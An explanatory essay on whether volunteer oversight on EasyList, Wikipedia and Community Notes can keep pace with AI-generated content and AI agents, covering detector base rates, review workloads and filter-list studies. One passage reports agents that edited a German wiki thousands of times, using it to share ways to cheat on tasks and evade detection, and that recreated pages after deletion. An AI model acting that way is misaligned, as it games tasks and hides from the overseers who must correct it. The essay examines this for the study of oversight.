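# Can volunteer oversight scale to AI-generated content and AI agents?

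## What is volunteer oversight, and what would AI ask of it?

In volunteer oversight, people who are mostly unpaid and not acting for a state check and correct what others publish or do online. Examples include a Wikipedia editor removing an insult from a biography and someone writing a rule to block a new kind of advertisement. Researchers sometimes call such work "civic labor", a term that *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among moderators on the discussion site Reddit, takes from the researcher Matias. The same study cites an estimate that Reddit's volunteers do work worth at least $3.4 million a year, or 2.8% of the company's 2019 revenue. Besides judging posts, moderators write local rules, settle quarrels and adapt the platform's general policies to their own community, work that outsiders see little of.

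AI text generators produce more of the material that volunteers already check. AI agents also act in ways that volunteers have rarely had to police. These agents are programs built on an AI model that take actions, such as editing a website, without a person directing each step.

### Three systems and their landlords

An ad blocker is a browser tool that uses a filter list, a shared text file of rules for what to block or hide. Volunteers write the rules, largely in response to user complaints. Thousands of lists exist, and *AutoFR* (2022), a paper on generating such rules by machine, identifies EasyList as the most widely used. EasyList's published credits list four authors. GitHub, a code-hosting company, stores the file for them, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for websites, delivers it. AdGuard, a company that maintains its own lists, reports in *EasyList is in trouble and so are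 many ad blockers* that Cloudflare throttled the file when Android devices in India pushed downloads to ten or twenty times their usual level, and that the volunteers could not afford Cloudflare's plan for large customers. Cloudflare later fixed the overload.

Anyone can edit most pages of Wikipedia, including people who want to insert hoaxes or abuse. Volunteers called patrollers check new edits and new articles, and they revert bad edits by restoring the earlier version of the page. Bots (automated accounts) such as ClueBot NG remove much of the obvious vandalism before a person sees it. The nonprofit Wikimedia Foundation hosts and runs the site, which has more than 67 million articles in 300 languages (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). The foundation's paid security teams and the volunteer editors share the work of finding and undoing abuse.

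Community Notes is the system on X, formerly Twitter, in which contributors write and rate short corrections that may appear under posts. The public sees a note only after a bridging algorithm, which rewards agreement between raters who usually disagree, gives it "helpful" status. Twitter launched the programme in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) reports that YouTube, TikTok and Meta have since started similar programmes. X publishes the algorithm and the ratings, so outsiders can examine how ratings determine which notes are displayed. EasyList's maintainers could move their text file to another host, although some links would break. Contributors to Community Notes have no such option, because X owns the posts, the accounts and the screen on which notes appear.

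### Judging content and judging behaviour

All three systems developed around one job, deciding whether a published advertisement, edit or post should stay. Most of the evidence is in front of the reviewer. For example, a patroller who doubts a sentence can check its source without knowing who wrote it.

Judging an agent's behaviour differs from judging content because the reviewer has to connect actions that may lie on several sites, find the operator (the person or company that runs the agent) and get the agent stopped. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, Reuters, September 2026) describes agents that made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, and used it as a message board for sharing ways to cheat on tasks and avoid detection. In June the site's moderator began deleting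 the pages. That was correct as a judgment of content, but the agents responded by creating backup pages. Nobody outside OpenAI publicly tied the activity to the company until two researchers came across it in late August. Their evidence went well beyond the text of any one page: the speed of the edits, the names in the signatures, server logs that pointed to Microsoft's cloud, and repeated visits to the site by OpenAI employees afterwards.

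Within days, other researchers had found traces of the agents on other sites. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) lists, among others, a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, which agents edited nearly 30 times from May to July, and text-sharing sites where agents exchanged more than 100 messages. The wiki's owner, seeing only the odd edits there, would have had little reason to suspect anything larger.

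Finding the operator is harder still, because no single party holds all the evidence. The model's supplier can log the model's inputs and outputs and the account they belong to, but it cannot see what the agent then does. The authority investigating a complaint can see the harm but not the account behind it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) calls this the observability gap and proposes that the authority place distinctive content where the agent will read it. The authority would then send that content and a narrow time window to the supplier, which would search its logs for a match. This works only for a body that has an authenticated, auditable relationship with the supplier, which a wiki moderator does not have.

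An earlier proposal, *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), called for identifiers that show which agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring of its activity, and logs for use after an incident. Here too, it is mostly the companies that deploy agents or provide services to them that can put these measures in place. A volunteer can block an agent's account on one site, but only the operator or the model company can reliably switch the agent off. Even basic information about agents is lacking. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 widely used agents, started from the observation that nobody could say clearly who develops the most consequential ones or in which fields they operate.

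### Errors, thresholds and base rates

Judging large amounts of content begins with sorting it. On Wikipedia, for example, a program can score each new edit by how likely it is to be bad and flag those that score above a threshold someone has chosen. Any threshold produces both false positives, where the system wrongly blocks, removes or flags a legitimate item, and false negatives, where it misses a harmful or unwanted one. Filter lists make both kinds of error, hiding legitimate content and letting advertisements through. *AutoFR* cites research by Alrizah and colleagues that traced most of EasyList's errors to mistakes by the list's own authors.

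The chance that a flag is correct depends heavily on the base rate, the share of incoming items that are bad. In an invented example, a wiki receives 10,000 edits a day, of which 5% are bad, and a detector catches 90% of the bad edits and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. The detector flags 450 of the 500 bad edits and misses 50. It also flags 95 of the 9,500 good edits. Reviewers therefore receive 545 flags, of which 95, or 17%, are wrong.

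Now suppose that only 1% of edits are bad, and leave the detector exactly as it was. It catches 90 of the 100 bad edits and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 good ones. Of 189 flags, 99 are wrong, which is 52%. A reviewer who has learned to trust the flags would now do harm more often than good by acting on them unread. In general, if b is the base rate, c the share of bad items that the detector catches and f the share of good items that it wrongly flags, then

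share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + cb].

So a volunteer can conclude little from a developer's claim that a detector is "99% accurate on human writing" until somebody has estimated b.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose a stricter setting catches only 70% of bad edits but wrongly flags just 0.2% of good ones. At the 5% base rate, it produces 369 flags, of which 19 are wrong, and misses 150 bad edits where the looser setting missed 50. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each error does, since a newcomer whose honest first edit is removed may never return, while a libel that stays up may hurt its subject. Volunteers usually have to argue out which setting to use, because there is no formula for weighing these harms.

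### From flags to hours

Review capacity is the number of items a group of volunteers can judge in a given time. If each flag takes 3 minutes, 545 flags take 1,635 minutes, or a little over 27 hours. At 30 minutes a day per volunteer, the wiki needs 55 volunteers every day. If the typical volunteer turns up one day in seven, the wiki needs a roster of 385.

Even a small daily shortfall adds up. If 545 flags arrive each day and fifty volunteers can clear 500, 45 are left over. After a month the backlog is 1,350, and a new flag waits nearly three days for review. The wait keeps growing until more volunteers join, fewer flags arrive, or someone decides to leave part of the queue unread.

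The 3-minute estimate is also for one person deciding alone. Community Notes needs ratings from several contributors before a note can appear, but a better way of combining those ratings can reduce the number needed. Goyal and colleagues tested a version of the algorithm that gives more weight to raters whose ratings track a note's quality. On heavily rated notes from the six months before the 2024 US election, it matched the standard model's accuracy with 26–40% fewer ratings.

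Figures for review time are scarce. Some of the most concrete come from a project outside the three systems, curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, works on it full time, but most of its seven-member security team does not. In 2025 the project was still paying rewards for reports of security flaws. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that each report occupied three or four people for perhaps 30 minutes, and sometimes for up to three hours. That is at least an hour and a half of combined labour per report, and some members had only about three hours a week for the project.

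### When making is cheap and checking is not

Volunteer oversight used to rely on a rough balance of effort, because a vandal or a careless contributor also had to spend time typing the edit or composing the report. AI removes most of that work but doesn't reduce the reviewer's. Hackaday's *The cURL project drops bug bounties due to AI slop* (2026) describes the false reports sent to curl as long texts that a language model produced in seconds and a person took far longer to work through. Over the same period, the share of reports that proved genuine fell from above 15% to below 5%, according to Stenberg. At an hour and a half per report, the review time for each real flaw rose from about 10 hours to more than 30.

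AI agents can also work continuously. After a suspected bot wrote several Wikipedia articles in March 2026, the editor Ilyas Lebleu told Adair (*Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, 2026) that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and disrupt the site on a larger scale than a human editor could, even one using a language model.

At curl, the burden on maintainers grew as machine-made reports improved. The project stopped paying rewards for reports in January 2026, and the number of reports dropped sharply. But according to Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, by late May it was receiving more than one a day, double the 2025 rate, and their quality was higher than ever. Good reports take longer to handle than bad ones because somebody has to confirm the flaw, write the fix, work out when the error entered the code and publish a warning. Most of the good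 reports did not describe real vulnerabilities. In one week of April, Stenberg counted seven reports, of which one was a real vulnerability, and many of the others in that period described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. The maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July, as Stenberg later explained. Curl may be an extreme case, since its numbers climbed in 2025 while those of comparable projects that paid rewards were flat or fell slightly, but it shows that filtering out bad reports does not necessarily reduce the number left to review.

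The same thing happens on the invented wiki if AI adds 5,000 bad edits a day to the original 10,000 edits and the detector stays the same. Only 2% of flags are now wrong, a much smaller share than before, but there are 5,045 flags a day, which need 505 volunteers. The number of bad edits that slip through each day is 550, up from 50.

AI can also speed up checking by fetching sources, comparing versions or summarising long reports. Suppose the volume of edits grows fivefold, with the same mix of good and bad ones.

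| Edits a day | Minutes per flag | Flags a day | Volunteers needed each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 | 545 | 55 |
| 50,000 | 3 | 2,725 | 273 |
| 50,000 | 1 | 2,725 | 91 |
| 50,000 | 0.6 | 2,725 | 55 |

The volunteers can keep pace only if they check edits faster by the same factor as volume grows, which here means one decision every 36 seconds. As decisions get faster, reviewers at some point merely approve what the tool proposes. The group could drop the human step and let the detector remove everything it flags. No one would spend time checking flagged edits, but at the original volume the detector would delete 95 good edits a day. Some of the people who made those edits would complain, and someone would have to review their complaints.

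Tools that must examine every item also face technical limits. *CoPE* (2025), a paper on a small content-labelling model, points out that they either run very fast, which limits their accuracy, or run after publication, which limits how much harm they can prevent. Volunteers also may not want to hand over the decision. *Altruism as Infrastructure* (2026), a study of moderators in a Bangladeshi Facebook group, cites interviews by Kuo and colleagues with 26 Facebook group moderators, who cared less about a tool's accuracy than about keeping the final say. If that holds widely, volunteers will still have to spend some time checking, even with better software.

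This arithmetic works poorly for agent behaviour. At 3 minutes each, the 15,000 edits on DseWiki would take 750 hours to review as content. An investigator would treat them as a single case, which one call to the right operator might end. Tracing an agent can therefore save an enormous amount of review time, but it takes skills and access that adding more patrollers does not supply.

Volunteer oversight scales if delay, error and workload all stay tolerable as volume grows. All three matter because a group can nearly always protect one at the expense of another. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) found that when ClueBot NG broke down for several spells in 2011, Wikipedia took almost twice as long to revert bad edits, though people did eventually revert them. An encyclopedia can often tolerate such a delay, but a late correction to a viral falsehood may fail its purpose. Goyal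 and colleagues note that Community Notes often appear after the period in which a correction would have mattered most. Volunteer groups also face strains other than volume. Volunteers fall into disputes over what to remove, a faction or company may capture the group for its own ends, burnout drives experienced people away, and outsiders who learn the rules can game them.

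## How do a few volunteers maintain the lists that ad blockers use?

Rick Petnel started EasyList in 2005 as a set of rules for Adblock, an early ad-blocking extension, and wanted it to be simple enough for others to understand and edit. After Petnel died in 2009, the German companion list's author took over, and several lead authors have followed, according to EasyList's history. Four maintainers, who go by Fanboy, MonztA, Khrin and Yuki2718, now have the right to change the list. They also maintain EasyPrivacy, which blocks tracking software, and several smaller lists. Alrizah, Zhu and colleagues reported in *Errors, Misunderstandings, and Attacks* (2019) that more than 173 million devices were using EasyList in January 2019.

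### From a complaint to a rule

Suppose that a reader of a cooking site sees a banner that the ad blocker should have stopped. The reader can report it in EasyList's forum, by email or on GitHub. EasyList's instructions ask for a report in preference to a ready-made change to the list, because the maintainers have to look at the site in either case. A maintainer opens the page, finds the address that supplies the banner and decides whether the list's policy covers it. EasyList does not directly target a site's promotion of its own products, for example, so a box advertising the cooking site's newsletter might stay. If the banner is an outside advert, the maintainer writes a rule such as

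`||ads.example^`

Adblock Plus' *How to write filters*, a guide for users of one popular ad blocker, explains the notation. The two vertical bars mark the start of a domain name, and the caret marks its end. The rule therefore blocks everything the browser requests from ads.example and its subdomains, but not requests to an unrelated address such as ads.example.org.

Now suppose that the cooking site gets its video player from the same company. The rule stops the player too, which is a false positive. The maintainer can repair the damage with an exception rule:

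`@@||ads.example/player.js`

The two @ signs cancel any blocking rule that matches the same request, so the browser loads the player and still blocks the banners. Some adverts are part of the page itself, so there is no separate request to block. A hiding rule such as `cooking.example##.ad-banner` makes the browser hide these adverts by concealing anything the site's code labels "ad-banner". *Who Filters the Filters* (Snyder, Vastel and Livshits, 2020) reports that the list held 71,217 rules in February 2019, of which 47% blocked requests, 44% hid parts of pages and 9% were exceptions.

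According to *Blocked or Broken?* (2022), a paper on detecting when such rules damage websites, the maintainer then reloads the page with the new rule, checks that the advert is gone and the site still works, and saves the rule to the public list. Ad blockers fetch the updated list at an interval set in the file, which used to be four days and later became one day in the version for Adblock Plus. The ad blocker compares each file that a page requests with the list, and stops the request only if a blocking rule matches and no exception does.

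Many people report missed adverts to EasyList, but a few contributors make most of the changes to the list. Between 2009 and 2018, 4,552 users reported missed adverts in EasyList's forum. Snyder and colleagues found that five contributors made 77% of the changes over roughly the same period. The pace is high for such a small group. In *Understanding Regional Filter Lists*, Böttger, Demir and colleagues (2025) counted 38,505 changes between April 2023 and April 2024, or about 105 a day, in the EasyList repository, which also holds the smaller lists.

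### How long mistakes last

A mistake in a filter rule can reach millions of browsers. To measure such mistakes, Alrizah and colleagues reconstructed the history of EasyList from November 2009 to December 2018, when it grew from 3,250 rules to more than 73,000 under 27 editors. They compared this history with 23,240 forum topics in which users had reported errors. Of these, 17,968 concerned missed adverts and 5,272 concerned false positives, where a rule had removed legitimate content. The researchers could match 5,284 reports to the exact change that fixed the problem, and 30% of those reports were about false positives.

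Working out when each false positive began was harder, because most of the affected pages had changed since. The researchers fetched old copies of the pages from the Internet Archive and applied two versions of EasyList to each one, the last before the fix and the first after it. The wrongly blocked content was whatever the earlier version removed and the later version left alone. They then traced that content back through older copies of the page, and the faulty rule back through older versions of the list, to find when the rule first blocked the content. They were able to reproduce 570 errors this way.

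More than half of these errors lasted over a month before anyone reported them, and only about 15% were reported within a day. Once a report arrived, the editors took 2.09 days on average to publish a fix, compared with 6.05 days for missed adverts.

Most of the delay came before the maintainers knew that anything was wrong. A likely reason is that readers can easily see an advert that the list missed, but when a rule hides a site's menu by mistake, they may not know the site had one, or may blame the site. Anonymous visitors and new forum members sent 57% of the reports about false positives, while more experienced members sent over two-thirds of the reports about missed adverts. EasyList's regular contributors therefore depend on newcomers and occasional visitors to tell them when a rule breaks a site. Errors on the least-visited sites tended to last longest.

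The figure of 2.09 days covers only reports that led to a confirmed fix, so it makes the process look somewhat better than it is. In the forum as a whole, 29% of the topics about missed adverts received no reply. Editors also had to read many reports that were of little use. Of the reports they rejected, 63% lacked necessary details, such as the name of the website, and about 8% came from people whose own computers were infected with malware that inserted adverts.

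Alrizah and colleagues assigned blame for the false positives by checking which came first, the rule or the content. They blamed EasyList's editors if a new rule matched a name that a site already used for a harmless part of its page, and the site's designer if the designer chose a name that matched an existing rule. Editors' rules caused about 65% of the errors and designers' choices about 35%, although designers caused more at the 500 most popular sites. Designers could avoid these errors by checking new names against the list, but the researchers saw little hope of cooperation, given the "enmity" between the two sides.

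Most of the editors' own errors came from rules that were too broad. In an example from Adblock Plus's guide, a rule that blocks any address containing "adv" also blocks a page called advice.html. A narrower rule avoids this but misses adverts from slightly different addresses. Maintainers therefore trade false positives against false negatives, like someone setting a detector's threshold, but they do it for each rule and without an estimate of either error rate.

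### What advertisers do about it

Advertisers lose money when a rule works, so some try to get around it. Alrizah and colleagues identified 15 types of countermeasure in EasyList's records, eight of which researchers had not studied before. They judged that the maintainers often responded late or ineffectively. They also compared the traffic of 1,400 advertising domains before and after EasyList blocked them, and found a statistically significant change for only 61%.

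The other 39% did not necessarily escape. The traffic figures covered all visitors, including the many who use no ad blocker, so a domain could lose every EasyList user and still show little change. Snyder and colleagues looked for evasion by tracking advertising material after a new rule began to match it. Over 74 days they found more than 2,000 instances of evasion, but these came from a subset of advertisers, and new rules generally kept blocking what they had blocked at first. They argued that evasion is unlikely to become the norm because it raises an advertiser's costs and can break the sites that carry the adverts.

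### Rules that match nothing

The same 74 days of measurement, between July and October 2018, mainly tested how much of EasyList has any effect. Each day a program visited 10,000 websites, made up of the 5,000 most popular and 5,000 drawn at random from the rest of the top million. On each site it opened the home page and up to three linked pages and recorded every request. The researchers then checked which rules would have matched those requests, leaving out hiding rules, which affect only what the reader sees. Of the remaining rules, 90.16% never matched a request and so gave no benefit in this kind of browsing. On an average day, only about 5% of the rules matched anything.

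New rules did no better. Maintainers added 2,202 during the test, about 30 a day, and 9.45% of these matched at least once. Those that matched did so 0.65 times a day on average, compared with 6.14 times for older rules. The maintainers seem to have dealt with the most common adverts years earlier. One rule from September 2010, which blocks images and some other material from folders called "ads" on .com sites, matched 748,330 times.

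Böttger and colleagues found much the same in 2024 with a wider range of lists. They tested EasyList and eight regional lists, which cover advertising in particular countries or languages, on 1.8 million pages opened from nine places around the world. Of 122,548 rules, 8,163, or about 7%, identified at least one tracking request. The 100 rules that identified the most requests accounted for 80% of the total, and the top 1,000 for 99%.

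People might still notice if maintainers deleted nine rules in ten. A rule written for one small site can match only if the test visits that site, and neither program logged in to websites as a person would. Both studies also count matches, but a rule that stops one malicious script may be worth more than a rule that stops a thousand banners. Snyder and colleagues also ran an ad blocker with only the rules that had proved useful. On the same 10,000 sites, browsers contacted nearly 18,000 more outside parties than with the full list, a rise of about 5%, which the researchers attributed to the missing rules.

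The 2024 test may also have misapplied some rules. One rule in the Chinese list, meant to block images on two named sites, matched material from 17,275 domains. Böttger and colleagues call this an apparent mistake by the rule's writer. But the rule is correctly restricted to the two sites according to Adblock Plus's guide, so the test may be at fault. If the test ignored such restrictions, the true share of useful rules would be, if anything, below 7%.

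### Why old rules stay, and what they cost

Over nine years, EasyList's maintainers added 124,615 rules and removed 52,146, according to Snyder and colleagues. Half of the removed rules had been in the list for more than 3.8 years. The list grew steadily except for a jump in 2013, when it merged with Fanboy's List, another large list.

This is largely because maintainers learn of problems through complaints. When an advert gets through, someone complains and a maintainer adds a rule. When an advertiser closes down or a site changes its design, the old rule stops matching and nobody complains. To remove it safely, a maintainer would have to establish that no site still needs it, which could take longer than writing it did. The work brings little reward, and a wrong deletion lets adverts back in. Corrections also make the lists longer. Editors fixed 869 of the false positives that Alrizah and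 colleagues examined by adding an exception. They did clear out dead exceptions every two or three months, since these can let adverts through, but this removed only 353 domains in nine years.

Long lists also cause problems for users. When Snyder and colleagues ran their tests, iPhones limited an ad blocker to 50,000 rules. EasyList's blocking rules and exceptions took up about 40,000 of these, which left little room for the regional lists that people browsing in other languages need. Preparing 40,000 rules for use took 7.4 seconds on an iPhone X, compared with 0.24 seconds for 1,000 rules.

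Better software can reduce the delay from checking rules without volunteers having to remove any. Snyder and colleagues changed Adblock Plus to check frequently used rules before each request and the rest in the background. If a background rule matched, it joined the rules checked first. This cut the delay per request by 62.5% while preserving more than 99% of the blocking. However, an advert matching a rarely used rule could load once before the ad blocker began to stop it.

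Unused rules also weaken the volunteers' position with browser makers. Under Manifest V3, Chrome's newer extension system, an ad blocker can no longer inspect each request and decide whether to block it. It has to give its rules to Chrome, which applies them and limits their number and complexity. *Agentic AI* (2026), a paper that compares AI agents with earlier tools for protecting users, notes that the weaknesses of filter lists, including their many unused rules, later supported the case for such limits. Firefox kept the older system, and the Brave browser applies the lists itself without an extension.

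Dead rules can also cause new errors, because a rule that matches nothing today can hide part of a page built next year.

### Why so few people are enough

A maintainer judges an advert once, and every subscriber's browser reuses that judgement for as long as the rule matches. The 2010 rule about "ads" folders can't have taken long to write, and eight years later it was matching about 10,000 times a day in a test of only 10,000 sites. If EasyList gained another 100 million users, most of them would see adverts that the maintainers had already dealt with. They would still send more reports, and the file would cost more to deliver, as the surge of downloads from India showed. Unlike a Wikipedia patroller's work, which grows with every edit, the maintainers' work grows mainly with the number of different adverts and how quickly they change.

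This may be why larger teams do not obviously produce better lists. Böttger and colleagues found no correlation between the number of requests a list blocked and either the number of people who maintained it or the number of changes they made. With so few lists to compare, the test could have missed a real effect. Still, a few well-chosen rules can evidently block more requests than a long list. The Japanese list, with only 5,633 rules beyond those in EasyList, blocked more requests than EasyList did in tests run from Japan on sites popular there.

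Letting users choose their lists also saves the maintainers work. Adblock Plus switches on EasyList by default, along with a list for the user's language, but users can turn these off, add others or write their own rules. People who dislike EasyList's policy can use another list, so the maintainers don't have to reach agreement with them, as Wikipedia editors must when they disagree about an article. Anyone can also publish a list in the same format for another purpose, and volunteers have done so for sites full of AI-generated material. Many users probably keep the defaults, though, which in Adblock Plus include exceptions, some paid for by advertisers, for "acceptable" adverts. Site owners can't choose which lists their visitors use and can only ask the maintainers to change a rule, which leads to quarrels.

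Mistakes are also fairly easy to undo. A blocking rule deletes nothing from the website, so once a maintainer removes it or adds an exception, the next update restores the content for everyone. Meanwhile, a reader who suspects the ad blocker can switch it off for that page. This makes it tolerable for one person to test a rule on one page and then send it to millions of browsers, which would be reckless if the rule destroyed what it matched. But a fix doesn't recover what was lost before anyone noticed the mistake, such as a small shop's sales during a month when its order form was hidden. Kaul Sahib and Lazarev (2022), who both work for Brave, say in *Bringing Content Blocking to the Masses* that broken sites are one reason why mostly experienced users have adopted these tools. Brave's paid staff improve the volunteers' lists and their compatibility with websites for 50 million daily users.

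A filter rule has to match something that stays the same, such as an address or a label in the page's code. If every advert looked different from the last, volunteers could not reuse their judgements, although choosing a list and undoing a mistake would work just as well. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, identifies this reliance on fixed patterns as one of the structural weaknesses of filter lists, since trackers keep changing while the rules do not.

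A tracker has to be disguised fairly thoroughly to get past the rules. *SST-Guard* (2026) tested EasyPrivacy on a form of Google Analytics that sends data about visitors through a server the website controls, which makes it harder to recognise by its domain. EasyPrivacy still blocked 93.5% of the 40,199 requests the researchers identified, because most of them kept a familiar pattern elsewhere in the address. When the researchers reported the gaps, the maintainers added rules to cover them. The result doesn't cover requests that the researchers' own detector missed.

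AI-generated text often has no such pattern, because a language model can write a thousand articles on one subject without repeating a sentence. A filter list can still block a website that publishes only AI-generated text, since the site's address stays the same. But it cannot pick out one machine-written paragraph in an encyclopedia that people want to keep reading, so each new paragraph there has to be judged separately.

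## How do bots and patrollers remove vandalism from Wikipedia?

In the last week of January 2026, people made about 700,000 edits to existing articles on the English Wikipedia, or about 100,000 a day, according to *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator*, a discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, the Wikimedia Foundation's public task tracker. Each edit has to be judged separately, so software removes the most obvious vandalism and people look for the rest.

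### The layers an edit passes through

Administrators, the experienced volunteers who can lock pages and block accounts, stop some vandals before they edit by running bots that block proxies (computers that hide a user's real IP address). Techdirt's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia’s Volunteers* (2026), an article on two decades of blocks on the English Wikipedia, attributes a sharp recent rise in blocking to these bots.

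When someone saves an edit, Wikipedia first checks it against edit filters, which are rules for catching known forms of abuse. A rule might, for example, stop a new account from replacing a whole article with one line. These filters catch many bad edits before publication, according to *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research* (2022). A bot called ClueBot NG then scores the published edit for likely vandalism and reverts it within seconds if the score is high enough.

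Human patrollers handle the vandalism that bots miss. Wikipedia's public list of recent changes has machine-learning filters that pick out edits likely to be damaging or made in bad faith. Many patrollers also use review programs such as Huggle, Twinkle and SWViewer, which a measurement plan on Wikimedia Phabricator treats separately from unaided patrolling. *VEWS* (2015), a paper on detecting vandals, describes an older program, STiki, which helped trusted users find vandalism using an edit's text and timing and the user's reputation.

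Editors can also put pages on a personal watchlist, which shows them every change to those pages. Someone who has followed an article for years may spot a false date that a patroller in a hurry would miss.

### How ClueBot NG scores an edit

ClueBot NG, a bot written by Christopher Breneman and Cobi Carter, detects vandalism on Wikipedia using a collection of past edits that volunteers have labelled as vandalism or constructive. Earlier bots searched for blacklisted words and other simple signs. They caught only 5–10% of vandalism, according to ClueBot NG's documentation on Wikipedia, *User:ClueBot NG*, and they also removed good edits that contained those words.

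The program first calculates statistics about the new edit, some of them based on its words. For each word the edit adds, the program compares how many vandal edits and how many constructive edits in the collection added the same word. Suppose the collection holds equal numbers of each, and 90 vandal edits and 10 constructive ones added "stupid", while 2 vandal edits and 98 constructive ones added "hectares". Adding "stupid" then raises the estimated chance of vandalism, and adding "hectares" lowers it. The program does a separate calculation of the same kind for two-word phrases.

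These estimates and many other statistics go into a neural network, a program that learns from examples how to combine many numbers into one. The network can discount a rude word if the rest of the edit looks sound, and can catch vandalism made of words that aren't in the collection. It gives each edit a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning that vandalism is more likely.

The operators choose how many false positives to tolerate, and the program calculates the threshold that catches the most vandalism within that limit. It calculates the threshold using labelled edits that the operators kept out of training, since a program tends to do better on examples it has already seen.

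The bot does not revert edits by users on a trusted list, or by users with many edits and few warnings. It reverts the same user on the same page only once a day, except on certain listed pages. If no exemption applies, the bot restores the earlier version and posts a warning on the user's talk page. A user who thinks the bot was wrong can redo the edit, delete the warning and report the mistake, which the maintainers examine.

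### What the threshold leaves to people

The documentation gives the tolerated false-positive rate as 0.1%, meaning that the bot may wrongly classify up to 0.1% of constructive edits as vandalism. The share of its reverts that are wrong is a different figure, which also depends on how common vandalism is. At this setting, the bot catches about 40% of vandalism, down from about 55% at an earlier setting of 0.25%.

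The table applies both settings to the invented wiki with 10,000 edits a day, before any exemptions.

| Bad edits a day | Tolerated false positives | Bad edits caught | Bad edits missed | Good edits removed | Share of reverts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.1% | 200 | 300 | 10 | 5% |
| 500 | 0.25% | 275 | 225 | 24 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 40 | 60 | 10 | 20% |
| 100 | 0.25% | 55 | 45 | 25 | 31% |

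With 500 bad edits a day, the stricter setting avoids reverting 14 good edits but leaves 75 more bad ones for patrollers to find. That is a reasonable tradeoff if patrollers can find them, because reverting good edits risks driving newcomers away. Halfaker et al. identify automated rejection as one of the main reasons Wikipedia began to retain fewer newcomers.

The exemptions leave more work for people. If a vandal repeats an edit a minute after the bot removes it, the edit will usually stay until a person removes it. The volunteers also labelled their examples for vandalism, so the bot is poorly equipped to detect a biased sentence added in good faith or a birth year changed from 1962 to 1964.

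### Four outages in 2011

ClueBot NG broke down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time, and Wikipedia took almost twice as long to revert bad edits during those periods. Geiger and Halfaker treated the breakdowns as a natural experiment. If the breakdowns were unrelated to the amount of vandalism, a change in how quickly Wikipedia reverted bad edits would show the bot's contribution. The researchers compared how quickly bots, people using review tools and people without them reviewed edits.

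During the outages, reviewers at first reverted a significantly smaller share of new edits and caught up only later. Geiger writes that people took over the work "but performed it at a far slower rate".

Wikipedia therefore depended on the bot mainly for speed. During outages, the other layers could find the same bad edits, but readers saw more vandalism before it was removed, and volunteers had to do the bot's work. The outages lasted weeks at most, so it is unclear whether volunteers would have kept up the extra work for a year.

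### Fewer reverts a day

ClueBot NG made 1,500 to 2,500 reverts on an average day at the time of the outages, and about a tenth as many by 2023, according to *What is the monthly edit rate of ClueBot NG?* (Samwalton9-WMF, 2023). A Foundation employee opened this discussion after noticing that the bot was far less active than a paper had reported. The daily average was 500 to 1,000 between 2013 and 2018, and 150 to 250 from 2019 to mid-2020. It then rose to about 500, where it stayed until the end of 2021, and dropped to 65 in August 2022. It was 150 to 200 from September 2022 to June 2023, when the data end.

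Damian Zaremba, the volunteer who maintains the bot, replied that nobody had changed its thresholds. As far as Zaremba knew, nobody had retrained the bot since Wikipedia approved it.

One possible cause was a lack of computing power. The Foundation hosts the bot for free but limits the processing power and memory it can use. Parts of the program had restarted 17,751 times in 96 days. Zaremba raised the bot's share of processing power to what appeared to be the maximum. The limits may have become a problem after the bot moved to a new hosting system in March 2022, but its reverts had already been falling for years by then.

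The Foundation employee suggested that reverts had fallen because people were making better edits, or because edit filters and locked pages were stopping more vandalism earlier. Zaremba's records partly fit this, since the bot was detecting less vandalism but still reverting a similar share of what it detected. But the records might look similar if the bot was missing vandalism, either because it was short of processing power and skipped edits or because its training examples no longer resembled current vandalism.

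People later undid about 16% of the bot's reverts in the early years, but only 8% in June 2023. Some of these people were vandals restoring their own work, so the share of reverts that were real mistakes was probably lower, unless many people whose good edits were removed didn't restore them. A rough calculation suggests that the exemptions prevent many mistakes. If the bot removed 0.1% of good edits, it would make close to 100 mistakes a day on the 100,000 daily edits of January 2026. In 2023, people undid only 12 to 16 of its reverts a day.

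Finding out what had happened to ClueBot NG depended largely on the free time of one volunteer, Zaremba, who expected to have little until December. Other Wikipedias have also had trouble with volunteer-run bots. The Foundation listed nine Wikipedias with volunteer-run anti-vandalism bots, including the Bulgarian and Portuguese editions. When staff began to compare the bots in 2026, the discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator showed that the Bulgarian bot had not run since August 2025 and that the Portuguese one had apparently been inactive since 2020.

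### Who supervises the bots

A faulty bot can damage thousands of articles before anyone notices. Wikipedia's bot policy therefore requires approval for each task a bot performs. The operator describes the task and shows that other editors want it done. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a committee of experienced volunteers, then usually allows a short trial. During the trial, the operator checks the bot's edits and repairs any mistakes. Anyone can comment before the group decides.

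*Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) describes one such request. In February 2013, Adam Shoreland asked to use a bot called Addbot for its 32nd task, deleting links between language editions that a central database, Wikidata, had made unnecessary. The group discussed and approved the request within two days, and Shoreland also sought approval from the other language editions involved.

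An approved bot edits from its own account, which must identify the operator, and the operator has to answer complaints and repair any damage. Wikipedia's policy generally bars unsupervised bots from making changes that need judgement, even spelling corrections, but it allows them to revert vandalism if they have a "community-accepted false positive rate". The editors whose work a bot may remove therefore have a say in that rate, along with the bot's programmers.

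If a bot goes wrong, an administrator can block its account. Administrators can also stop ClueBot NG by changing the text of a designated page to "False". Every bot edit stays in the edited page's public history, with a summary of what the bot was doing. But the programmer writes these summaries in advance, so they can be wrong when the bot malfunctions. In 2016, a bot called CyberBot II deleted parts of references in edits it had labeled as "rescuing" them.

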